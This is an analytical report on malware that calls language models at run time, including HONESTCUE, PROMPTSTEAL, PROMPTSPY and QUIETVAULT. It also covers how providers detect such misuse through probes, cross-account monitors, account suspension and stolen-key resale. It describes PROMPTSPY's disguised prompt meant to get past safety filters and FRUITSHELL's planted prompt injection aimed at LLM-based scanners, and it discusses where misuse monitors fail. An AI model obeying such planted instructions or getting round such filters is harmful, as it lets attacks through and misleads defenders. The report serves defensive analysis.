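Gemini has refused requests that were more openly harmful. The same GTIG report describes UNC795, a group based in China that used Gemini several days a week to fix code and build tools for break-ins. The group's activity triggered Google's safety systems, and Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things that Google's policies forbid. HONESTCUE requests only an ordinary component from Gemini, and the malware carries out the rest of the attack. GTIG expects other attackers to use models in the same way.

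Google could refuse every request for download code, but it would also turn away many programmers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the same difficulty for hacking requests in general in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They note that harmful prompts closely resemble valuable requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble the even more common requests for programming help.

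### A filter that reads one prompt at a time

As an invented example, suppose Gemini receives 1,000,000 requests for download code, 100 of them from malware. A filter catches 90% of the malware requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Source of the request | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary programmers and programs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
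| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the filter's alerts is genuine. A flagged request is about 89 times as likely to come from malware as a request picked at random, but malware requests are so rare that even a 1% error rate on ordinary requests produces far more false alerts than real ones. If Google blocked everything the filter flagged, it would turn away 111 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If it asked staff to review the alerts, they would read about 112 prompts to find one from malware, and might not recognise it because its wording looks like the rest.

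For half of its alerts to be genuine, the filter would have to catch 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 11,000. The 90% rate is optimistic for HONESTCUE, because a filter can only catch prompts that differ from ordinary ones, and GTIG argues that HONESTCUE's prompts hardly do.

Catching slightly more of the malware does not help if false alarms rise too. A second invented filter that caught 93% of the malware requests but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would give 93 true alerts and 49,995 false ones. For real filters, even the detection rate depends on who decides what counts as harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a detector for hacking misuse and used an LLM to label what was harmful, so any score measured against those labels partly reflects agreement with another model.

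Kramár and colleagues worked on a cheaper filter called an activation probe, a small model that uses the numbers Gemini has already computed while processing a prompt to estimate whether the prompt is an attempt at misuse. On their test data, the best probes performed about as well as an LLM acting as judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They got better results than with either method alone by accepting the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to an LLM. In choosing the cut-off scores, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms, which fits what the table shows.

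The filter needs less compute, which makes it practical to check far more traffic, but it doesn't supply the missing context because the LLM that handles uncertain cases reads the same prompt as the probe. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

Google has put probes based on this work into what the team calls "user-facing instances of Gemini". It is unclear whether that includes the model API that HONESTCUE uses. The paper appeared in January 2026, four months after GTIG first saw HONESTCUE, so the probes may not have been running when the developer tested the malware.

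### What many requests can show together

A provider can examine prompts together instead of judging each one alone. HONESTCUE's prompt is hard-coded, so every copy of the same version sends the same words. If the copies also share an API key, one account will send identical requests from many different places. GTIG limited its claim to a prompt "devoid of any context", and this pattern of requests would provide some context.

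Repetition is good evidence that a program is sending the requests, but much weaker evidence of which program. Suppose that TideClock has 5,000 users and asks Gemini for its download code every time it starts. Google would receive the same short prompt thousands of times, from thousands of home networks, all with one key. Counting alerts for each account would not help much either, because the filter's mistakes are not spread evenly. If it wrongly flags TideClock's prompt once, it will probably flag it every time.

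Still, TideClock would be strange software. A programmer who wants a few lines of download code normally asks for them once and puts them in the finished program, because requesting them again on every computer is slower, costs money and may fail. Legitimate programs have good reason to repeat a request for a summary or a translation, since the input changes each time, but little reason to repeat this one. The reply to GTIG is therefore partly right. Google can use repetition to find a short list of accounts that deserve a closer look, but repetition is not enough to justify closing them.

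It also needs many requests. HONESTCUE's developer was probably still testing the malware, and a few test machines would send few requests. The pattern would become clear only after the malware had spread and done some damage.

Several research teams and companies published work in 2026 on detecting misuse across many requests, but none of it tests malware like HONESTCUE. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split a hacking task between accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. Its monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, an LLM examines them together. In simulated traffic, this caught the attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that judged each conversation separately, and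 it added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

The advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew. In the main experiments, ordinary conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to one, while the ratio in the invented example is 9,999 to one. Brown and colleagues' method also adds up weak signals, so it works only if each request looks at least slightly suspicious. HONESTCUE's requests would be easy to group because they are identical, but a group of prompts that all score near zero might never reach the LLM.

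Other work concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) examined what a provider can learn from the text of requests when nothing else links the accounts. The study used about a million real chat messages for development and 17 later weeks of traffic for the final test. The monitor caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that checked accounts one at a time caught essentially none.

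Khilar found that the main obstacle to detecting a campaign was ordinary users who also behave alike, such as students with the same homework or a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. A monitor can pick out a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than the most distinctive of these innocent groups. In one test, groups of accounts running a standard set of maths questions triggered the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. Khilar found no usable detector when the campaign's accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total.

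The method worked much better when the provider already knew some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the total, although Khilar also gave it information about the campaign's size that a real provider would lack. A captured malware sample could give the provider known accounts to start from.

AI companies have also reported results from their own services. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three other AI developers. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which may not look unusual until someone connects the accounts. In October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data such campaigns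 collect by around 90% to 99%. GTIG says that Google's systems recognised the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini in real time and that this lowered the risk, but it does not say by how much.

Cutting the number of answers by 90% would do less against HONESTCUE than against someone copying a model. Copying a model takes an enormous number of answers, so losing most of them can ruin the project. HONESTCUE needs only one usable reply for each computer it infects, so each reply that got through would still start an attack.

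Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyber operations, and says the company disrupted the activity in every one. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they illustrate what it can catch but don't show what share of misuse it catches.

### What Google can do about an account

Google can use a classifier, such as the probes described above, to score requests separately from the model that answers them. It can also retrain Gemini to refuse certain requests. Both controls depend on recognising something harmful in the text. Google can close an account without recognising harmful text if it has other evidence about who is using the account.

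| Control | Possible effect on HONESTCUE | What Google has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block the request or the reply | It strengthened them using what it learned from attackers, but gave no detection rate |
| Changes to the model | Gemini declines to write the code | It used the state-backed groups' activity to improve refusals, but gave no refusal rate |
| Suspending accounts and projects | Every copy that relies on the account loses access to Gemini | It did this in several other cases, but did not say how long the effect lasted |
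| Revoking an API key | Copies with that key stop working, while the account stays open | It did not list this as a separate measure |
| Linking accounts to known samples | Reveals the account behind a captured file | It described no such link for HONESTCUE |

The clearest example of suspension in GTIG's February report is Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI for criminals. GTIG found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled all the accounts it had identified and the associated projects in AI Studio, its website for developers who build with Gemini. In May, GTIG reported that Google had also disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, the Android backdoor. Google has announced no action specifically against HONESTCUE.

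Suspension could be very effective against malware of this kind. If every copy of HONESTCUE carried the same fixed key, Google could cut all of them off from Gemini at once, including copies on computers that nobody knew were infected. They would then fail when they needed the second stage. A computer already running the final payload would stay infected, because that program comes from another host and may not need Gemini.

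A mistaken suspension, however, does far more harm than a mistaken refusal, which only makes one programmer rephrase a question. If Google wrongly closes TideClock's account, the program stops working properly for all 5,000 users, so Google has good reason to want stronger evidence before it suspends an account.

A malware sample can supply such evidence. If an analyst finds an API key in a malicious file, Google can look up the account it belongs to, even if the prompt seems harmless. If the file contains only a readable prompt, Google could search its records for the same text, provided it has kept them. In either case, Google only has to decide whether the request came from known malware, not whether asking for download code is malicious in general. GTIG had many HONESTCUE samples, so it could probably have used this method. But someone has to find a sample first, and a more careful developer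 than HONESTCUE's might not have uploaded any to VirusTotal.

### Stolen and resold access

All of this works best when the account belongs to the attacker. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) and Mandiant, describes a growing trade that makes this less likely, in which criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and use the AI models those companies pay for. According to David's summary of the report in *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some lost $1 million in total before the access ended.

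According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, GTIG found that the trade already has specialists, with some groups breaking in and others running the resale business. The resellers pool stolen credentials, measure each customer's usage and hide where requests come from. One reseller offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, David writes, and Google believes the service runs on stolen keys.

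Demand for underground AI accounts seems to be rising. SecurityBrief reports that average underground prices for accounts tied to Gemini, Claude and popular coding tools more than doubled during the year, according to GTIG's September findings. GTIG attributed this to the cost of premium models and computing power. Prices might also have risen because providers were closing accounts faster, and price data alone can't show which explanation is right.

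Suspending an account works less well when the attacker is using stolen access. The name and payment details on the account lead investigators to the victim, and the victim's normal traffic makes the malicious requests harder to pick out. Suspension also harms the victim company, perhaps by shutting down a product that its customers rely on. Revoking only the stolen key is better, because the owner can create a new one and carry on. But this fails if the thief still has access to the cloud account and can create new keys too, which one group in GTIG's investigation tried to do.

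Resale makes the malware's requests harder to pick out, because a reseller mixes them with those of its other customers. Khilar identifies relayed traffic as the hardest case for a monitor that has only the text of requests, because much of it comes from ordinary users. In May, GTIG recommended that providers analyse network data associated with these relay services, and said that such data helps Google disrupt them. It gave no figures for how much of the traffic Google can trace.

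Attackers can also replace banned accounts and revoked API keys. GTIG observed a group linked to China trying to automate the registration of premium accounts, which would make banned ones easier to replace. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key without reinstalling it, so revoking the old key may interrupt the malware only briefly. GTIG has not reported such a feature in HONESTCUE. If HONESTCUE's key cannot be changed remotely, revoking it would permanently disable every copy that carries it, and the developer would have to distribute new ones.

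The owner of a stolen key may notice the theft before Google does, usually from the bill. Resellers run up huge charges by serving many customers with expensive models. But HONESTCUE requests one short program at a time, which costs very little, so a company that uses Gemini every day could easily pay for the requests without noticing.

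## How do the other malware families that Google named use AI?

GTIG's reports name several other malware families with AI features, and five of them use a model while they run. PROMPTFLUX uses one to rewrite its own code, PROMPTSTEAL to generate commands, PROMPTLOCK to write new code, and PROMPTSPY to decide where to tap on a phone's screen. QUIETVAULT searches for files using an AI tool that the victim has already installed. GTIG listed FRUITSHELL alongside most of these, but it does not query a model.

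### Four kinds of request

TideClock, the invented tide program, could make each kind of request for a harmless reason. It could request code that draws a chart, a one-line Windows command that lists the user's saved charts, or a tidier version of its own source code from a model. It could also send a description of the screen and have the model choose the button that closes an advertisement. The first three replies are text that the computer can run, sometimes after compiling it. The last reply only identifies a button, and TideClock already contains the code that presses it.

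| Family | What it does | Where the model runs | Request to the model | Use of the reply | GTIG's status label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONESTCUE | Downloads and starts other malware | Google's servers (Gemini) | New C# code | Compiles it and runs it in memory | None, but "likely" a proof of concept |
| PROMPTFLUX | Opens a decoy installer and tries to spread | Google's servers (Gemini) | Code for evading antivirus software, or a full rewrite of itself | Meant to replace the old version, but with that function switched off | Experimental |
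| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents and details of the computer | Hugging Face's platform (Qwen) | Windows commands | Runs them without checking them | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTLOCK | Searches for, steals and encrypts files | Hardware that its operator chooses | New scripts in the Lua language | Runs them on the infected computer | Experimental |
| PROMPTSPY | Gives attackers control of an Android phone | Google's servers (Gemini) | Decisions about the next action on the screen | Simulates the tap or swipe | None |
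| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' access tokens | Wherever the victim's own AI tool runs its model | A search for files that may hold secrets | Uses the results to find more to steal | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Gives attackers remote control of a computer | Inside a defender's security product | None | None | Observed in operations |

The status labels come from GTIG's November 2025 report. HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY have none because GTIG first described them later, in reports without such labels.

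In the detailed descriptions in the same November report, GTIG says that PROMPTFLUX is built to disguise its code through a model, while PROMPTSTEAL uses a model only to generate commands. The report's summary doesn't make this distinction. It gives both families as examples, then says that "these tools" generate malicious scripts, disguise their own code and create malicious functions on demand.

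### A rewrite of itself: PROMPTFLUX

GTIG classes PROMPTFLUX as a dropper written in VBScript. According to GTIG's table, its main feature is that it gets Gemini to rewrite its source code and saves the new version in the Startup folder, whose programs Windows starts when the user logs in. PROMPTFLUX also opens an embedded decoy installer, so the victim sees what looks like an ordinary installation, and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

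The PROMPTFLUX samples did less than the table suggests. A component that the developer named "Thinking Robot" periodically requests code from Gemini for evading antivirus software, and the malware saves the replies in a log file. But the developer had disabled the function that would have updated the program, so the malware did not change. GTIG took the unused function and the log as clear signs that the developer wanted a script that would evolve over time. This conclusion about the developer's aim is reasonable, but GTIG does not report that a rewritten copy ever ran.

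GTIG also found a version of PROMPTFLUX that replaces the Thinking Robot function with one that prompts Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. Each new copy has to keep the decoy, the API key and the rewriting instructions for the process to continue. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* presents hourly rewriting as PROMPTFLUX's general behavior, although it also notes that the malware is experimental. GTIG described hourly rewriting in only one of several versions and did not say how well it worked.

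GTIG found that PROMPTFLUX had shown no ability to compromise a victim, which is a little surprising because the program tries to spread to other drives. GTIG does not explain why, but it mentions no data theft or remote control, and the only program it describes PROMPTFLUX opening is a decoy. A program like this could spread without giving its developer anything useful.

Losing access to Gemini would disrupt HONESTCUE more than PROMPTFLUX, because HONESTCUE would have no second stage. PROMPTFLUX is already a complete script before it contacts Gemini. Without a reply, its code would stay the same, and defenders could update scanners to recognise it.

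PROMPTFLUX's prompts also differ from HONESTCUE's. They openly ask for help evading antivirus software, so the wording alone gives Gemini a reason to refuse. After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google strengthened its classifiers and the model, which GTIG says enables Gemini to refuse to assist with attacks of this kind. Training Gemini to refuse such requests would not necessarily make it refuse HONESTCUE's more ordinary ones.

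### Commands: PROMPTSTEAL

PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of attackers using a model during a real attack. In June 2025, GTIG identified APT28 using it against Ukraine, which GTIG called its first observation of malware querying an LLM in live operations. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) confirms that PROMPTSTEAL is the same software that CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG.

CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) reports that the malware reached its targets by email. On 10 July 2025, the team learned of emails sent to Ukrainian government bodies in the name of a ministry representative, from an account that the senders had broken into. The emails carried an archive whose name suggested a PDF document, but it contained a Python program. CERT-UA found at least two more variants, one of which had the file name of an "uncensored" AI image generator. GTIG describes the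 same disguise, in which the program guides the victim through generating an image while it contacts Hugging Face in the background.

PROMPTSTEAL sends fixed task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model. GTIG published two of these prompts. One is for commands that collect details of the computer, its running programs and its network, and the other is for commands that find documents in the user's usual folders and copy them to one place. The model replies with one-line Windows commands. PROMPTSTEAL runs them "blindly", as GTIG puts it, then sends the results to a server that the attackers control.

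PROMPTSTEAL's process is simpler than HONESTCUE's because Windows can run the commands as they arrive, without a compiler or a second stage in a separate programming language. An analyst can also learn from PROMPTSTEAL's prompts what the attackers want to steal, whereas HONESTCUE's prompts reveal only that another program will follow. The wording of PROMPTSTEAL's commands may vary between replies, but the task stays the same because the developer wrote the descriptions in advance.

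CERT-UA made the connection to APT28 with moderate confidence, while GTIG names the group without qualification. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from the Ukrainian government service that includes CERT-UA, repeats CERT-UA's assessment and describes APT28 as controlled by Russian special services. GTIG dates its finding to June, before CERT-UA received its report in July, so GTIG may have had separate evidence. It did not publish any such evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how independent the two attributions are.

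They also disagree about what PROMPTSTEAL was the first to do. MITRE ATT&CK calls it the first known malware to integrate AI directly into its attack workflow, while GTIG's claim covers only live operations. MITRE's claim is hard to defend because HYAS Labs had already demonstrated a keylogger that obtained code from a model, and researchers have since described MalTerminal, which may also be older. Neither of those programs has a known victim, so neither contradicts GTIG's claim.

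After PROMPTSTEAL was discovered, GTIG found newer samples in which the developers had made the code harder to read and changed how it communicates with their server. The variants that CERT-UA reported also differed in how they sent out the stolen data. These are ordinary improvements to malware, and none uses the model in a new way.

### Decisions: PROMPTSPY

PROMPTSPY, the Android backdoor that ESET discovered, does not request any code or commands. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives an instruction about what to do next. The first public reports described a single use for this, which was to pin the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps so that it would keep running. GTIG's May 2026 report describes the process in more detail:

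1. PROMPTSPY uses Android's accessibility interface, which exists to support tools such as screen readers, to obtain the layout of the visible screen as structured text.
2. It combines this text with a fixed prompt and a goal, and sends them to the model gemini-2.5-flash-lite.
3. Gemini replies with a type of action and a position on the screen.
4. PROMPTSPY simulates a finger tapping or swiping at that position.

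PROMPTSPY uses the model for a task that its developer could not have fully scripted in advance. The position of a button depends on the phone and on what the user has open, so the request has to change with the screen. A developer could have written HONESTCUE's second stage in advance, because a program that downloads a file can be the same on every computer.

The prompt also disguises its purpose by giving the model a harmless role and presenting the task as a geometry problem about the boundaries of objects on a screen. GTIG thinks the role is meant to get past the model's safety filters.

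A separate part of PROMPTSPY supplies the goal, so the same prompt could be used for many tasks. GTIG inferred from this design that the developers probably intended it for several kinds of interaction with the phone. The only specific task that GTIG attributes to Gemini is the one in the earlier reports, keeping the app open.

Many of PROMPTSPY's other features appear to be conventional. It can record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later. If the victim tries to uninstall the app, it covers the button with an invisible layer that blocks taps. Its operators can also restart it through a Google messaging service when the phone has been idle. GTIG does not say that any of these features use Gemini.

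In GTIG's description of PROMPTSPY, Gemini chooses the next action towards a goal that the malware gives it, and conventional code does the rest. GTIG presents the malware as a sign of a shift towards "autonomous attack orchestration", although that phrase suggests a model running a whole attack. GTIG's later reports describe more ambitious systems. In its November 2026 report, GTIG says that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously.

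GTIG gave PROMPTSPY no status label and described no particular victim. In May 2026 it said that Google's current detection had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play, the official Android app store. That finding doesn't cover apps that Android users install from elsewhere.

### New code from a research prototype: PROMPTLOCK

Of these families, PROMPTLOCK is the most similar to HONESTCUE in what it requests from an LLM. GTIG describes it as ransomware for Windows and Linux that gets an LLM to write scripts while the malware runs. The scripts, written in the programming language Lua, search the computer, send out data and encrypt files.

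HONESTCUE uses a model to write a short downloader, which fetches the harmful program from somewhere else, while PROMPTLOCK uses a model to write the code that steals and encrypts the files. A provider that examined only the model's replies would therefore be more likely to recognise PROMPTLOCK's as harmful, although many legitimate programs also encrypt files.

Researchers at New York University built PROMPTLOCK as a prototype and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET found it there in August 2025 and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, and the researchers then recognised it as their own. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. GTIG's table correctly calls PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept and labels it "experimental", but it doesn't mention the university, so a reader could easily assume that an attacker was experimenting.

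The case shows that experienced malware analysts can mistake a research project on VirusTotal for an attacker's work. HONESTCUE could also be a research project, but its payloads on Discord make an attacker the more likely explanation.

### The victim's own AI tool: QUIETVAULT

QUIETVAULT is a credential stealer written in JavaScript. It looks for tokens, which are secret strings that let a program act for a user without a password. It mainly targets tokens for GitHub, where developers store code, and npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. GTIG says QUIETVAULT uploads what it finds to a public GitHub repository. The malware also uses AI command-line tools on the infected computer to look for other secrets.

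Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* identifies QUIETVAULT as the malicious code that attackers put into Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, in August 2025. GTIG's table entry does not say where the malware came from. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's own account, does not use Google's name for the malware but describes the same behaviour, so the link to the Nx compromise is well supported.

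Nx had about 6 million installs a week. The attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows to steal the team's publishing token, then published malicious versions of several Nx packages. A script in these packages ran automatically after installation. npm removed the malicious versions after four hours. Strumpflohner dates their publication to 26 August, while Google Cloud says that the attackers exploited the flaw on 24 August. Both dates could be right, because the attackers had to exploit the flaw before they could publish.

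The script searched for AI command-line tools, which developers use by typing requests into a terminal. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* names them as Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. These tools can examine files on the computer in normal use. The prompt, which Google Cloud published in shortened form, instructs the tool to find configuration files and similar text files and list their locations, but not their contents. QUIETVAULT's own code presumably stole the files.

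QUIETVAULT fits the four kinds of request less neatly than the other families do. It comes closest to requesting decisions, because the tool has to work out how to search and which files matter. Unlike PROMPTSPY, which carries out each of Gemini's decisions itself, QUIETVAULT hands the whole task to the tool and waits for a list. The tool may run several commands that QUIETVAULT's developer never wrote or requested.

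Mandiant investigated one break-in that began with QUIETVAULT. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, and an update ran the malware, which stole the employee's GitHub token and published it. Attackers used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment, and a group that GTIG calls UNC6426 moved from there into the company's Amazon cloud account. The group had full administrator rights in less than 72 hours. It copied files, shut down production servers and made the company's private code repositories public.

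It is unclear whether AI made any difference to this attack. Google Cloud says that QUIETVAULT used the AI tool to "attempt" its search, but not whether the search succeeded. Strumpflohner also writes that the packages "attempted" to use such tools. The stolen GitHub token was enough for the steps that followed, and Google Cloud does not say that the AI search found it.

Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* goes further and suggests that the use of AI looked almost like a test, because an ordinary search command could have done the same thing. This is a fair point about a list of file locations, and a fixed command would also have worked on computers without an AI tool. An AI tool might recognise an unusually named file that a fixed search would miss, but no source shows that this happened here.

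### Reaching a model without calling a commercial API

HONESTCUE, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY contact Gemini's API directly, and PROMPTSTEAL contacts Hugging Face's. QUIETVAULT and PROMPTLOCK do not have to contact a commercial model API directly, each for a different reason.

QUIETVAULT uses an AI tool that the victim has already installed and logged in to. The malware starts the tool and gives it a prompt, and the tool sends a request to its provider, which may be a company such as Anthropic or Google. The request comes from the provider's own software and a genuine customer's account, and QUIETVAULT contains no key that the provider could trace to the attacker. If the victim has no suitable AI tool, this part of the attack fails, but the malware can still steal tokens.

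PROMPTLOCK can run without a commercial AI provider. The New York University prototype used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. It reached the model through Ollama, a free program for running such models. OpenAI receives no requests, so it cannot refuse them, record them or suspend an account. Few office computers have a copy of the model, so the malware might have to send its requests over the network to a machine that does.

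PROMPTSTEAL falls between these cases. It used Qwen2.5-Coder, which is also an open-weight model, but it did so through Hugging Face, with access tokens that GTIG thinks were stolen. Hugging Face could revoke those tokens once it knew about them, but neither Google nor the model's maker could. Whether a provider can stop a request depends more on where the model runs than on who made it.

Google's controls over HONESTCUE are therefore of limited use against other malware. Closing an account would not stop a program that used an open-weight model on the attacker's server. With QUIETVAULT, it would mean closing the victims' accounts.

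### AI features that involve no request

GTIG describes FRUITSHELL as a reverse shell, a program that connects from an infected computer to an attacker's server and runs the commands it receives. It is written in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, and its code is publicly available. The file contains prompts meant for a model that a security product might use to examine it, not for a model that the attacker uses.

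Such a product might give a suspicious file to an LLM and ask whether it is dangerous. The model reads the whole file as text, including any instruction to treat the file as safe. If the model follows that instruction, the product may let the file through. Security researchers call planting such an instruction prompt injection. GTIG says that FRUITSHELL's prompts are meant to bypass AI-based analysis, but does not report whether they succeeded.

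FRUITSHELL therefore makes none of the four kinds of request. It gets no code, rewritten copy or decisions from a model, and its commands come from the attacker's server. It would work the same way if every AI company refused requests from malware. The text has no effect on security products that don't use an LLM.

Two families in GTIG's May 2026 report also make no request to a model while they run. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which attackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations, hide their harmful code among large amounts of harmless code that GTIG believes an LLM wrote. Comments in CANFAIL's code describe some blocks as unused. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, which has nothing to do with its purpose as a downloader. GTIG lists both in the same table as HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX because all four use AI to avoid detection.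 But the model wrote its code for CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM before the attack began, so their files already contain it.

These differences weaken the claim in GTIG's November report that attackers "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Of the three families labelled "observed in operations", FRUITSHELL never uses a model, and QUIETVAULT's search with an AI tool may have contributed nothing. Only PROMPTSTEAL was used in a real attack in which a model supplied commands central to the theft.

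Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of GTIG, was slightly more cautious in her own article, writing that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. She also described a shift from experimentation to wider use. The first description fits the table better, because two of the families were experimental, one of them a university project, and attackers had added an AI feature to malware that could steal credentials without it.

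## What does generating code at run time gain an attacker?

An attacker can get most of HONESTCUE's advantages without an AI model. An ordinary downloader also leaves the final payload out of its own file, and attackers were compiling C# on victims' computers before LLMs could write it for them. A model may write the code differently for each victim, and the code arrives from a service that many organisations trust. But the malware then depends on an API key and a provider, runs code that nobody has tested, and may leave a copy of every request in the provider's records. For a program as simple as HONESTCUE's second stage, the public evidence suggests that these drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

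### The same attack without a model

HONESTCUE's developer could instead have written the second stage once and posted the C# text on a public code-sharing site, for the original program to fetch, compile in memory and run. A file scanner would still have found no second-stage code in the original file, and a network monitor would still have recorded a connection to a well-known service.

Investigators would be better off if the malware downloaded its code from a web page with fixed contents. An analyst who found the address could download the code that victims received, and the site could delete it. Gemini writes its reply when the request arrives, so there is no page to download or delete. Google may have the reply in its records, but an outside analyst can't read those.

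| | Ordinary downloader | Downloader that fetches source code | HONESTCUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the download code comes from | The original file | A web page | Gemini, during the attack |
| Whether the developer can test that code first | Yes | Yes | No, only other replies to the same prompt |
| Whether it changes between victims | Only if the developer changes it | Only if the developer changes it | Possibly, with no extra work |
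| Who can interrupt the attack | The payload's host | The hosts of the page and the payload | Google and the payload's host |
| Where an investigator might find the code | In the file | On the page, while it exists | In memory or in Google's records |

HONESTCUE's developer also has one fewer file to host, but this helps only a little because the final payload still needs a host. Defenders can still block that host's address, and the malware now also depends on a second outside service, the Gemini API, which can fail.

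A model could also write code to suit a particular computer, which a fixed page cannot do. However, the HONESTCUE prompts that GTIG published contain no details of the victim's machine, so every copy requests the same program.

HYAS Labs had already demonstrated generating code at run time in 2023, with a keylogger that obtained some of its functions from OpenAI's model. HONESTCUE matters mainly as a sign that someone who was probably not a researcher had started trying the technique.

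### How much model-written code varies

Nobody has published a comparison of Gemini's replies to HONESTCUE. The nearest evidence is *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026), a study from universities in Madrid and Naples. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 versions of a data-stealing program in Lua. Each version had one part to find files, one to encrypt them, one to send them out, and one to join the other three together. For 100 versions the model received only a description of the task, and for the other 100 it was also told to differ from earlier versions. Automated tests rejected code that did not work, so broken programs could not inflate the results.

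To compare two versions, the team turned each one into a tree of its grammatical elements and counted the fewest edits that would change one tree into the other:

distance = fewest edits ÷ number of elements in the larger tree

A distance of 0 means two programs have the same structure, and higher numbers mean they share less of it. The team also looked for short code sequences that could serve as antivirus signatures, and calculated how many would be needed to catch all 100 versions.

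| Part of the program | Average distance, task description only | Average distance, told to vary | Signatures needed for all 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | At most 3 |
| Encrypting files | 0.38 | 0.43 | At most 3 |
| Sending files | 0.24 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Joining the parts | 0.09 | 0.38 | 1 |

The model varied its code a good deal even without being told to. For example, it used five different encryption designs. But a single signature for the joining script would have caught every complete program, because that script always loaded the other parts by the same file names. Hortea and colleagues call this variety "wide but shallow".

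The signature result depends heavily on the experiment's design. The instructions fixed the names of the program's parts so that they would fit together, and the team acknowledges that a program written as a single piece would lack these shared elements. The team also chose the signatures after examining all 100 versions, whereas a defender who had captured only one would have to guess which of its features the others shared.

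HONESTCUE's second stage is a single short program with no parts to join, but the joining script may still be the best guide to how much that program varies. When the model had only the task description, the script left it few choices, and the average distance was just 0.09. HONESTCUE's detailed download prompts also leave little choice, so Gemini's replies may differ only in small ways. This guess is based on a different model and programming language, but sending the prompts from the HONESTCUE samples to Gemini many times could settle it.

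The study raises a bigger doubt about the value of run-time generation, because its hypothetical attacker generates and tests each program in advance, and the program never calls a model from the victim's computer. Each finished version cost about $0.41 when the model was given only the task description and $0.73 when it was also told to vary the code, after the provider's discount for repeated text. An attacker can therefore make a different program for every victim for less than a dollar each and know that it works before sending it.

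### Rules that fail and behaviour that stays the same

A second experiment seems to contradict the first. *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) found that signatures for AI-written malware went out of date almost at once. The team, from University College Cork, had an AI coding tool write a shell script (a text file of commands) that packed up a folder and sent it to a server. The tool then wrote rules to detect the script, using YARA, a widely used language for describing patterns in files. Next it wrote six more versions of the script, updating the rules after each one. Each version had to evade all the rules written so far, and all six did.

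The team then ran the scripts under two monitoring tools, strace and Falco. For every version, strace recorded the script opening the folder, starting a program to pack it, and connecting to the server. Falco, which has rules for suspicious events on a running system, reported both the file access and the connection every time. The versions used different programs to send the data, but they all had to make a connection to send it.

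Both halves of this result came from favourable conditions. The YARA rules were narrow, and Roedig and colleagues say a person would probably have written broader ones. The Falco rules named the exact folder and network port used in the experiment, which a real defender would not know beforehand. The team reported no tests on harmless scripts, so the experiment does not show how many false alarms broader behavioural rules would cause.

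The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In Cork, the tool had the rules and wrote each new version to evade them. In the Madrid and Naples study, the model had no information about the signatures, which the team chose afterwards. HONESTCUE is closer to the second case. Its prompt is fixed, so any variation in the replies is accidental and not aimed at a particular scanner. An attacker who prepares versions in advance can test each one against antivirus products and discard those they detect, but HONESTCUE has to run whatever code Gemini returns.

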